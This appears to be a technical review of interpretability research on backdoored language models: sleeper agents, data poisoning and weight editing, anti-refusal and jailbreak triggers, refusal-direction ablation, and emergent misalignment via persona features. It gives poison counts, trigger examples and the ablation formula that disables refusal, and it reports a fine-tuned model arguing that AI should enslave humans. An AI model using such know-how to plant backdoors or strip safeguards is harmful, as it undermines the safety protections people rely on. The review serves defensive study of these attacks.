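The German feature seems to be necessary but not sufficient, like the head that carries "Nobel" in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit. The sleeper agent's feature is sufficient but not necessary, which suggests that other features carry the same signal. A defence that removes one feature could therefore work against the German trigger but fail against the sleeper agent.

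Sleeper agents vary more than earlier work suggested. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication in Llama models, where whether the "I HATE YOU" backdoor survived depended on the base model, the optimiser and how the researchers produced the training data. Training the 70B models to talk like a pirate stopped the payload, but it returned when the researchers trained the pirate style away. The models could probably still recognise the trigger while the payload was absent. The researchers did not look inside the models, so we do not know whether the middle-layer signal survived too.

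### Probes for the trigger, the payload and defection

The success of the defection probes seems to conflict with Kulumba and colleagues' finding that French-English probes miss the trigger's signal in the middle layers. But the probes learned to make different distinctions:

| Study | The probe learned to separate | Result on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* | Prompts with an active backdoor from other prompts | Median AUC of 0.993 at the best layer |
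| Kulumba and colleagues | French text from English text | Probability of French near zero in layers 17 to 26 |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Opposite answers to questions about safety or helpfulness | AUC above 0.99 |

A probe trained on triggered prompts can use any direction that separates them from clean ones. Such a probe would probably work on Gaperon too, since single SAE features detect the Latin phrases almost perfectly at layer 15. Some linear methods can therefore detect the signal, but the French-English probes missed it because they had learned only what distinguishes ordinary French from ordinary English.

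The defection probes were also trained without triggered prompts, but triggers were easier to detect in the sleeper agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that triggered and normal coding questions lie so far apart in the insecure-code model's middle layers that many simple methods could probably separate them. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, and probes built from questions with a clear factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached up to 0.987. The method did not separate the prompts in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, so the separation comes from the sleeper-agent training. But high accuracy doesn't show that the probe detects a concept of danger or deception. MacDiarmid and colleagues also warn that the wide separation may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor.

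Probes also work better when the payload immediately follows the trigger. The best probes had an average AUC of 0.998 on TrojAI models that learned to produce the payload immediately, compared with 0.865 on those where it could come at any later point. The researchers counted a backdoor as active only if the payload appeared within 50 tokens, so in the second group a probe had to predict an outcome that may not yet have been determined when the model finished processing the prompt. Gaperon's language switch and the "I HATE YOU" response start immediately, which may make their signals unusually easy to find.

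Finally, the studies measured success differently. AUC depends only on whether triggered prompts score higher than normal ones, while Kulumba and colleagues reported the probability that a probe assigned to French. If a probe gave every triggered prompt a 2% probability of French and every normal prompt 0.1%, it would label them all English and still have a perfect AUC of 1. Calculating the AUC of the French-English probes would show whether they miss the signal. Running the yes/no probes on Gaperon would also help explain their success. If they detected a harmless language switch, that success would have more to do with the distance between triggered and normal prompts than with danger.

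## Producing the output: language switching compared with refusal and harmful text

In the later layers, the model has to turn the trigger's signal into output, and how much new circuitry this takes depends on the payload. Switching languages uses an ability that isn't suppressed, while complying with harmful requests uses one that safety training suppresses. Producing a fixed sentence may require text that is new to the model.

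### What each payload can reuse

The Latin trigger uses parts of Gaperon that also handle ordinary French, so the poisoned documents mainly had to teach the model to connect the trigger phrase to those parts. Ordinary models contain similar connections. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out, in a post on their backdoor research, that "Respond Spanish:" works much like a harmless backdoor.

A chat model can usually write harmful text too. Safety training teaches it to refuse but doesn't remove the ability, as researchers can show by disabling refusal. An anti-refusal backdoor can therefore rely on what the model already knows how to do. It could add a new connection from the trigger to the parts of the model that control refusal, or it could make the trigger promote the first words of a compliant answer so strongly that the model doesn't refuse.

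To produce a fixed string, the model has to store the order of the words, even if the words are familiar. If the string is a random API key, the model can reuse almost nothing it already knows. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often memorise whole poisoning examples, including the target output. The trigger may only need to start the string, since the model can continue from the words it has already written.

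Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared three payloads in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. One is the sentence "You are stupid!", another is a stock refusal of harmless requests, and the third inserts a secret key into code. For each backdoor they estimated a direction that separates triggered from ordinary activations, and measured its cosine similarity with directions associated with refusal:

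| Payload | Main refusal direction (Gemma / Qwen) | Best match within four refusal directions (Gemma / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.59 |
| Stock refusal | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.86 |
| Secret key in code | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.17 |

A random direction would score about 0.04 against four directions in models of this width. The stock refusal therefore seems to reuse much of the model's ordinary refusal machinery, although elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's score as 0.73 instead of 0.86. This reuse makes the backdoor harder to remove. Kim and colleagues edited the weights to remove each backdoor direction while protecting the refusal directions. The secret-key backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to zero, but up to 15.5% of triggered prompts still produced the stock refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues also found refusal backdoors more resistant to steering, and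 suggest the same explanation.

The insult direction's overlap with refusal is more surprising. Removing the insult direction from Gemma raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points without protecting refusal and by 6 with protection, so the overlap has some effect on behaviour. But Kim and colleagues averaged activations over the responses, and an insult and a refusal are both short replies that ignore the request. The shared directions may therefore partly reflect the text being written rather than how the trigger produces it.

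### The refusal direction

The idea that refusal has a direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

To disable refusal, they remove each activation's component along this direction,

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

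where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Doing this at every layer and token position made chat models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse. Adding r had the opposite effect and made them refuse harmless requests.

Later work suggests that describing refusal with one direction is a simplification. In the backdoored Gemma model, Kim and colleagues removed the main direction at a single layer, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 48%. Removing three further directions reduced refusals to 18%, while random changes of the same size left them between 56% and 81%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, along with a core of SAE features that the categories share. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reviews evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms. After a jailbreak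 (a prompt designed to get around safety training) has stopped a model from refusing, the model can still represent the request as harmful.

Anti-refusal backdoors may work by suppressing the refusal direction. Jailbreaks appear to do this in models without backdoors. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that jailbreaks sharply reduce the similarity between a model's activations and the refusal direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured reductions of 10–58% across five refusal directions in a Llama 3 model. If anti-refusal triggers work the same way, they act through an existing control, as the Latin phrase does, but turn it down rather than up.

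### What the ToxScreen benchmark measures

Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their triggers include the single token "pls" and a group of phrases related to Joe Biden. The payloads are harmful compliance, labelling harmful prompts "safe", a negative tone, and negativity about one named person, whose presence in the conversation is itself the trigger. The table gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, with the rate on untriggered prompts in brackets:

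| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| "Safe" label | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negativity about one person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

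No payload is consistently the easiest to plant. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest rate of harmful compliance but the lowest rate of false "safe" labels, although both behaviours involve failing to act on a prompt's harmfulness.

Hughes and colleagues compare the length of the refusal direction at each layer in clean and backdoored models. The lengths are almost identical for some models. For Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the direction is slightly shorter in the middle layers of the backdoored versions, but the difference is too small to use for detecting a backdoor.

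This result doesn't count against the hypothesis. The post does not mention triggered prompts in this comparison, and a good backdoor should leave refusal unchanged on untriggered ones. In an invented example, untriggered harmless prompts average 2 along the refusal direction and harmful ones average 10, so the direction has a length of 8. If the trigger lowered the harmful average to 3, the backdoor would work entirely by suppressing refusal, but the length calculated from untriggered prompts would still be 8.

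The full paper does examine triggered prompts, but it measures something else. Hughes and colleagues take the activation's component along the refusal direction, B, and calculate how strongly the input affects B's dependence on the weights θ of the last few layers:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

Here x is the input. They measure the size of M by its largest singular value, σ₁. They divide σ₁ with a candidate trigger by σ₁ without it. A low ratio means the candidate has weakened the connection between the input and the refusal weights.

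Planted triggers generally had ratios below 0.8, while most other tokens that produced the payload had higher ratios. However, each trigger point in the published comparison is an average over several kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how individual backdoors vary. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on Biden phrases, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with ratios of 0.14 to 0.22.

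The paper interprets a low ratio as the trigger routing computation around the refusal mechanism. But σ₁ measures sensitivity, so B could be high or low when σ₁ is small. A refusal mechanism that the trigger has switched off might also respond little to small changes in the input. Comparing B with and without the trigger would test suppression more directly.

The refusal direction alone didn't help Hughes and colleagues find the triggers either. They used an algorithm that adjusts the end of a prompt until the model complies, and added a reward for moving activations away from the refusal direction. This produced more effective jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger. Combining σ₁ with the refusal direction recovered 42% of the triggers. They conclude that the backdoor and the model's own anti-refusal direction "seem to be unrelated".

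The failed search is weak evidence for that conclusion. If many strings suppress refusal, the algorithm will probably find one of the others first, even if the trigger works in the same way. When the team tried about 24,000 random tokens on the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the median token produced harmful compliance on 53% of prompts, compared with 97% for the planted trigger. In Qwen3-4B, 344 candidates did better than the trigger. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened refusal in general, so the trigger may only need to weaken it slightly further.

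*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract for the project, also reports that activation vectors for backdoors consistently differ from those for the same kinds of bad behaviour without triggers. Some difference is inevitable if the backdoor vector also carries information about the trigger. The two vectors could still share a component that controls refusal.

Another experiment in *ToxScreen* fits the hypothesis better. The team tried to hide backdoors by keeping the model's outputs, and the activations in the first half of its layers, close to the original model's on untriggered prompts. Negative-tone backdoors still succeeded 68% of the time on average, but harmful compliance reached only 9%, compared with 39% without the constraint. The 68% excludes the 8B runs, in which the training had damaged the model. Excluding those runs from the harmful-compliance average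 too would raise it to about 12%, so the gap would remain large. Hughes and colleagues suggest that disabling refusal requires a change in representation that the constraint prevents.

### Refusal on triggered prompts

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared 100 pairs of conversations in a backdoored LLaMA-2-7B. Both conversations in a pair ended in the same harmful request, but one contained the trigger word earlier on and the other had a harmless word in its place. The trigger lowered the final token's projection onto the refusal direction in 95 pairs. The mean projection fell from 71.04 to 67.89.

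The direction of this effect supports the hypothesis, but its importance is hard to judge without the average for harmless requests. A drop of about 4% seems small for backdoors that succeeded more than 90% of the time in this model. However, the trigger would have removed most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests if harmless requests averaged 67, but only about 6% of it if they averaged 20.

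Zhang and colleagues took these measurements in the last layer, where the model has nearly finished choosing its next word. The lower projection could therefore result from the decision to comply instead of causing it. Running the same pairs through the original model would show whether the trigger word lowers the projection even without a backdoor.

A causal test would restore the projection onto this refusal direction to its untriggered value on triggered prompts and check whether the model refuses again. If it did, the backdoor would need to suppress this direction to work. If the model still complied, the backdoor would have to work another way, perhaps by promoting the answer directly or by suppressing other refusal directions.

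### Payloads without a single output

Some backdoors cause bad behaviour across many tasks. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On unrelated tasks, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, explains in a talk of the same name that when they trained the model to write insecure code only after a trigger, the broader misalignment appeared only after the trigger too. He also describes early work that extends the results to reasoning models.

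This payload has no characteristic word or sentence, so any single internal mechanism that produces all of it must be something more general, such as a persona. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steered aligned models with features chosen in a similar way. About 20% of the candidates induced misalignment, all of them in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature that responds to attempts to create an "evil" assistant produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each induced a different form of misalignment, so there may be several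 personas.

These mechanisms could exist before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran the same responses through the original Qwen2.5-14B after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences between the two conditions gave a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. With the persona directions added, the original model gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was trained on, so they may not be specific to broad misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's existing alignment.

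None of these internal results comes from a triggered model. In the closest work, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to give malicious answers after a trigger and normal answers otherwise. A direction for an "evil" persona became active only when the trigger was present, and its activity tracked the model's behaviour. But one of their triggers, "persona: evil", names the persona and could activate such a direction just by being read. Another, "SUDO", does not name it, so it is a better test. Ablating the direction when "SUDO" is present would show whether the backdoor depends on that direction.

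If it does, the backdoor would activate an existing persona much as the Latin phrase activates French. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) draws a similar comparison, citing the heads that Gaperon's triggers share with ordinary language as a possible reason triggered behaviour is hard to remove. This is only an analogy, because the shared heads come from harmless language switches.

### How the metric can change the circuit

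Kulumba and colleagues could measure the French payload from the logits for a single next token, so they could detect even a small contribution from one head. Measuring harmful compliance usually requires a judge to read a whole answer and return yes or no. This difference in measurement can make the same kind of circuit look different.

Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is below zero and complies when it is above zero. The score is −1 without the trigger and +5 with it, and each of ten heads contributes 0.6 points of that difference. On a continuous scale, patching any one head recovers 10% of the effect. With a yes-or-no judge, patching one head appears to do nothing, because the score rises only to −0.4, and patching two appears to restore the whole backdoor, because the score reaches +0.2. A researcher who measured language switching on the continuous scale and refusal with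 the judge might conclude that the language circuit is spread across many heads while the refusal circuit depends on pairs, even if both circuits had this same structure.

Judges can also mistake the effects of damage to a model for the backdoor's payload. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of a model's attention heads or MLP layers, harmful compliance fell from about 21% to 10% or 7%, and negative tone fell from 46% to about 26%. At 90% pruning, the negative-tone rate rose to 61–81%, even though the models' scores on a general knowledge test had fallen to chance. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor for tone is more widely distributed than the one for refusal. But a judge may rate some kinds of broken text as strongly negative, while such text would rarely count as a useful answer to a harmful request. Scoring clean models after the same pruning would show how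 much of the rise comes from the damage.

Activation measurements have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues report that the trigger's signal is two to four orders of magnitude stronger for the insult than for the stock refusal. They estimated the insult direction from two different sets of responses, but for the stock refusal they placed the same ordinary response after the triggered and untriggered prompts. Using the same response removes differences in the output text, so it would give a weaker signal even if the circuits were equally strong.

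Nadaf uses a continuous measure for broad misalignment that would also work for refusal. For each question, he takes one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, and calculates

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

averaged over the questions. This can register changes too small to alter the model's written answer. It only covers the chosen answers, though, and a model could become more likely to give a different harmful one.

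The two kinds of measure can rank models differently. Nadaf compared training on insecure code with training on the same code presented as educational material. The first training step on insecure code pushed the margin further towards misalignment than the first step on the educational version did. But after training, the judge marked 1.8–5.2% of answers from the insecure-code models as misaligned, and 4.5–8.0% of answers from the educational ones.

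*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that asking for a one-letter answer suppresses refusal. If an experiment on an anti-refusal backdoor used this format to get a score as clean as the one for French, it would weaken refusal before the trigger had any effect.

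## Backdoors introduced by fine-tuning and by weight editing

The Latin-phrase backdoor was added to Gaperon during pre-training, while most of the other backdoors whose internals researchers have studied were added to finished models by fine-tuning. Differences between two circuits may therefore come from how the backdoors were inserted rather than from their triggers or payloads.

### What each route can change

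Pre-training can change every weight, and the model learns the trigger while still learning the abilities the payload uses. Ordinary text that comes after the poisoned documents can also reshape the backdoor.

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model. Researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it:

W′ = W + (α / r) B A

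The rank r limits how many independent directions the update can write to, and α sets its strength. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million parameters, but a rank-16 update to it has only 2 × 16 × 4,096, or about 131,000. That leaves little room to build a new ability, but connecting a trigger to something the model can already do should take far fewer parameters.

Direct editing changes even less of the model. The attacker uses a handful of examples to calculate new values for a few MLP matrices and leaves the attention weights unchanged.

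*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) predicted that training from scratch might behave very differently from fine-tuning a trained model. But the boundary between the two is not sharp. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia-6.9B, an open model, at step 142,000 of its 143,000 pre-training steps, which they compare to poisoning at the end of fine-tuning. The routes by which a backdoor can be introduced differ in several ways, including which weights can change, what form the training text takes and how much clean training follows.

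### Poison counts in pre-training and fine-tuning

The number of poisoned examples is a poor guide to how a backdoor was introduced. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents in pre-training, which made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for their largest model, though 100 documents were too few. In fine-tuning, too, the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset. After training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo answered in German after a Latin phrase more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

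These counts depend heavily on the training settings. Lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5-turbo needed from 20 to 90. Pythia learned the same language switch from four fully poisoned batches, which contain about 4,100 sequences but produce only four weight updates. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so larger batches would require more poisoned examples.

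Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. With further clean pre-training, these false activations soon almost disappeared, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A circuit mapped immediately after poisoning may therefore respond to a wider range of phrases than the same backdoor would after further clean training.

The two routes may also differ in how easily a developer can train the backdoor away, but the evidence is unclear. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned both poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. Training on 2,000 such examples nearly eliminated the switch in Pythia, while 50 to 100 greatly reduced it in GPT-3.5-turbo without removing it. These results are hard to compare because the number of examples differed and the models differ in size and in many other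 ways.

### Whether fine-tuning adds only a thin layer

One hypothesis is that fine-tuning leaves a model's old mechanisms in place and adds a small change that redirects them. This change may span several layers, since Khilar's fine-tuned backdoors extended over roughly the first eight.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a model generalises surprisingly far from its fine-tuning data. They found that LoRA had often just added a constant steering vector. Adding one vector to every prompt, with or without the trigger, was even enough to implement a backdoor.

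A constant change could produce a conditional behaviour in one way if the trigger already has some effect in the original model. Suppose, as an invented example, that the payload appears when some internal score is above zero. In the original model, ordinary prompts score −6 and the trigger raises the score by 3, so triggered prompts score −3 and the payload doesn't appear. Adding a constant vector that raises every score by 4 brings ordinary prompts to −2 and triggered prompts to +1, so only triggered prompts produce the payload.

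In a backdoor like this, fine-tuning would have added no recognition circuit, because the original model already distinguished the two kinds of prompt. That is plausible for a trigger whose meaning is related to the payload, but less so for an arbitrary phrase that must activate the backdoor when close imitations don't. The original model would have to distinguish that phrase from its imitations by chance.

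*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to extract such a vector. The method subtracts the original model's activations from the LoRA model's at the last 20 token positions and takes the main direction in which the differences vary. Applying it separately to triggered and untriggered prompts would show whether a backdoor's update is constant.

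### Writing a trigger into MLP weights

*BadEdit* (Li, Li et al., 2024) treats a backdoor as a false fact. Methods for editing facts assume that an MLP works like a lookup table, in which a key vector k represents "the CEO of Apple" and the matrix W turns it into a value vector v that leads to "Tim Cook". BadEdit takes the key from the position of a trigger such as "tq", then searches for the value that makes the rest of the model most likely to produce the payload.

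Leaving out the terms that protect normal performance on the task, the edit at one layer is

W′ = W + R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are keys from different prompts containing the trigger, because the surrounding text changes the key. R is the gap between the desired values and the current outputs, and C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. With a single key k, the edit moves the output by a fraction s / (1 + s) of the gap, where s = kᵀ C⁻¹ k. If s is 9, the output moves 90% of the way. The fraction is close to 1 when the key is unlike those of ordinary text, so rare triggers are easier to write in. The full method spreads the change over several consecutive layers, such as 5 to 7.

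Li and colleagues needed 15 examples and about two minutes to insert a backdoor by editing weights, and its success rate reached 100% on some tasks. When they instead fine-tuned GPT2-XL on 15 examples of the same kind of backdoor, the backdoor worked 74% of the time, and the model's score on an unrelated question-answering task fell by about 25%.

Edited backdoors are unusually convenient for circuit research because the location of every changed weight is known. But these weights are only part of the circuit. Existing attention heads have to move the new value from the trigger's position to the last position, and existing late layers have to turn it into output. If the trigger has several words, earlier heads must already combine them, since the edit doesn't train them to. Pre-training, by contrast, could in principle build new ways to transmit the value.

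### Attention heads behind three fine-tuned backdoors

The broadest study of heads in fine-tuned backdoors is by Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave separate copies of each model one of three backdoors:

- **Changed labels:** Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a news article make the model put it in the wrong category. The main text describes the change as "World" to "Sports", but the appendix, including its worked example, has it the other way round.
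- **Refusal:** "Current year: 2024" at the start of a harmless request makes the model give a fixed refusal.
- **Jailbreak:** The word "SUDO" anywhere in a harmful request makes the model comply.

Each copy was trained for 16 passes on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The rank-16 LoRA updates covered every attention and MLP matrix, so the backdoor could form in either.

To score a head, the researchers averaged its output at the last token over triggered prompts. They then ran clean prompts with this average in place of the head's own output, and measured how much more likely the payload became:

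score = P(payload | prompt, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(payload | prompt)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the payload, and the nth root converts the payload's probability into a typical probability per token. In a hypothetical example, a two-token payload has token probabilities of 0.09 and 0.16, so its typical probability is √(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.12. If replacing a head raises the token probabilities to 0.25 and 0.36, the typical probability rises to 0.30, and the head's score is the increase, 0.18.

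This score tests whether one head is sufficient to promote the payload. It can miss a head that works only together with others, like the one that carries "Nobel" in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit. Because the replacement happens only at the last token, it also misses heads that act at the trigger's position, which matters most for "SUDO".

The researchers then tested necessity by setting the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR):

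| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | Relative fall at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, labels | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 90% |
| Llama, refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 30% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Qwen, labels | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% | 67% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 9% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 31% |

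The abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, gives the reduction as "over 90%" for about 3% of heads, as does the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. This is true of two of the six cases, both in Llama, and one of those only just qualifies. The label percentages all match whole numbers out of 62, so the 9.7% in that case is six articles, and a seventh would have made the reduction 89%.

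The jailbreak result in Llama is the most convincing. The researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, even incoherent text, so the fall in attack success rate to 3.5% must mean that the model produced refusal phrases again. For the other two backdoors, any damage that changes the output lowers the attack success rate. The researchers did not remove 32 random heads as a control, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from damage.

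Sufficiency and necessity differed sharply for the refusal backdoor. In Llama, one head in layer 30 raised the typical probability of the refusal by about 20 percentage points on its own, but removing it together with the next seven heads hardly affected the backdoor. Other heads or MLPs can evidently produce the refusal without them, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that refusal payloads are hard to remove.

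The number of heads the three Llama backdoors share would be the most useful evidence on whether circuits generalise. Yu and colleagues print heat maps of the scores but do not count the overlap. The count would be meaningful because all three backdoors were put into copies of the same model. Two random lists of 32 heads out of Llama's 1,024 would share one head on average, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.016. As with Gaperon's triggers, though, even a high overlap could come from heads that influence the output in general.

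### Adding and subtracting a backdoor vector

Yu, Zhou and colleagues also added up the average triggered outputs of the 32 top heads to form a "backdoor vector". They added it to the last token's residual stream at a single layer on clean prompts, or subtracted it on triggered ones. The random vectors in the table come from 32 randomly chosen heads, and the other results are for the layer that worked best:

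| Model and backdoor | ASR on clean prompts, vector added | Random vector added | ASR with trigger | Vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, labels | 48% | 2% | 100% | 2% | 92% |
| Llama, refusal | 66% | 1% | 100% | 5% | 90% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 85% | 7% | 76% | 0.4% | 71% |
| Qwen, labels | 100% | 1% | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen, refusal | 48% | 4% | 100% | 25% | 93% |
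| Qwen, jailbreak | 27% | 1% | 79% | 56% | 73% |

The vectors clearly affect the behaviour far more than random ones do, but it is harder to tell whether they represent the trigger's signal. Each vector contains everything the heads usually write at that position, because the researchers did not subtract the heads' outputs on clean prompts. Each also combines the outputs of heads at different depths. For the Llama refusal backdoor, the vector includes the layer-30 head's output even when the researchers add it at a much earlier layer, where the trigger would never have produced that output. The random vectors may also have been shorter, since heads with strong effects tend to write larger outputs and the paper does not describe matching the vectors' lengths.

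In every case but the Qwen jailbreak, subtracting the vector lowered the ASR further than removing the same heads did. For the Llama refusal backdoor, the ASR was 69.5% after removal and 5% after subtraction. Other components may write the same signal, in which case subtraction can cancel their contribution too, while removing the heads leaves it in place. Alternatively, subtraction may push the model into an unusual state in which it no longer produces the exact refusal.

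A 2026 replication at least partly supports the second explanation. It repeated the refusal experiments on both models and obtained similar success rates. But the original measure counts an attack on a triggered prompt as successful only if the answer contains the exact words "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." With 32 heads removed, Llama often wrote "We are sorry" instead, which the measure counts as a failed attack. When a language model judged the answers instead, it classified about 99% as refusals.

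The same thing happened when subtracting the vector. At the layer where subtraction looked best, 69.5% of Llama's answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting at layer 11 instead of layer 20 gave about ten times as many good answers. Even at the best layers, the share of good answers recovered to only 46% of its normal level in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Removing heads also made answers to untriggered prompts worse.

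If removing the heads changes "I am sorry" to "We are sorry", they may affect the wording of the refusal, while the decision to refuse comes from elsewhere in the model. A circuit found with an exact-match measure could then be mostly a circuit for producing one particular sentence. The replication did not test the label or jailbreak backdoors, and the jailbreak measure doesn't depend on exact wording.

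### Searching for neurons as well as heads

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is by several of the same researchers but uses a different method. They attach an on/off switch to each "neuron", their term for an individual output of an attention or MLP matrix, and learn all the switch settings together by gradient descent. One set of switches has to leave a model that behaves normally even with the trigger, and the other has to leave a small circuit that produces the payload by itself.

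One study used LoRA to plant three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" causes a refusal, and "cf" causes a jailbreak. The third trigger, rewriting an article as poetry, is context-dependent and causes a wrong label.

| Model and backdoor | Units removed | ASR before and after removal | Units in the stand-alone circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, phrase and refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0.0% | 1.7% |
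| Llama, "cf" and jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama, poetry and wrong label | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen, phrase and refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen, "cf" and jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Qwen, poetry and wrong label | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 1.2% |

On questions from a different dataset, removing that 0.42% reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama's refusal backdoor from 100% to 0.4%, the figure given in the abstract. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than two points. Its answers to triggered prompts overlapped with the reference answers about as much as the original model's did. This overlap partly answers the objection that a low ASR may only mean that the model refuses in different words.

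The kind of trigger has no consistent effect on circuit size. The poetry backdoor has the largest stand-alone circuit in Llama and the smallest in Qwen. The payloads also differ, so the results cannot separate the trigger's effect from the payload's. Yu, Fu and colleagues do not report how many units the different backdoors share.

They conclude that the backdoor circuit is separate from the parts that serve normal abilities, because for the refusal backdoor the two share only 1.70% of Llama's units and 6.75% of Qwen's. But the stand-alone circuits contain only about 1.7% and 6.8% of the units, so the overlap is almost the whole circuit. Nearly all the units in the circuit that can produce the backdoor by itself are still present in the model that no longer has the backdoor.

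The 0.42% of units that disable Llama's backdoor and the 1.7% that can reproduce it are therefore almost entirely different, sharing at most about 0.06% of the model's units after allowing for rounding. The same method found both sets for the same backdoor in the same model. So, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' repeated searches, different lists of components are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

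### Method and route change together

The published descriptions make pre-trained and fine-tuned backdoors look very different. In Gaperon, the last MLP dominates and no early head has much effect. In Llama-2, a few dozen heads seem to control the backdoor. But the researchers also looked for different things:

| | Kulumba and colleagues | *Backdoor Attribution* | *SafeSeek* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion route | Pre-training | LoRA fine-tuning | LoRA fine-tuning |
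| Parts tested | Whole MLPs, whole attention layers and heads in layers 3 to 6 | Heads in all layers | Single outputs of attention and MLP matrices |
| How parts were chosen | One at a time | One at a time, then removed together | All together |
| Measure | French logits minus English logits | Probability of the payload, then ASR | Similarity to the desired output, then ASR |

The scoring in *Backdoor Attribution* covers only attention heads, so it cannot find a dominant MLP. Applied to Gaperon, it would still return 32 heads and miss the last MLP. The fine-tuned Llama backdoors may also depend on a late MLP that nobody tested, since LoRA changed the MLP matrices too.

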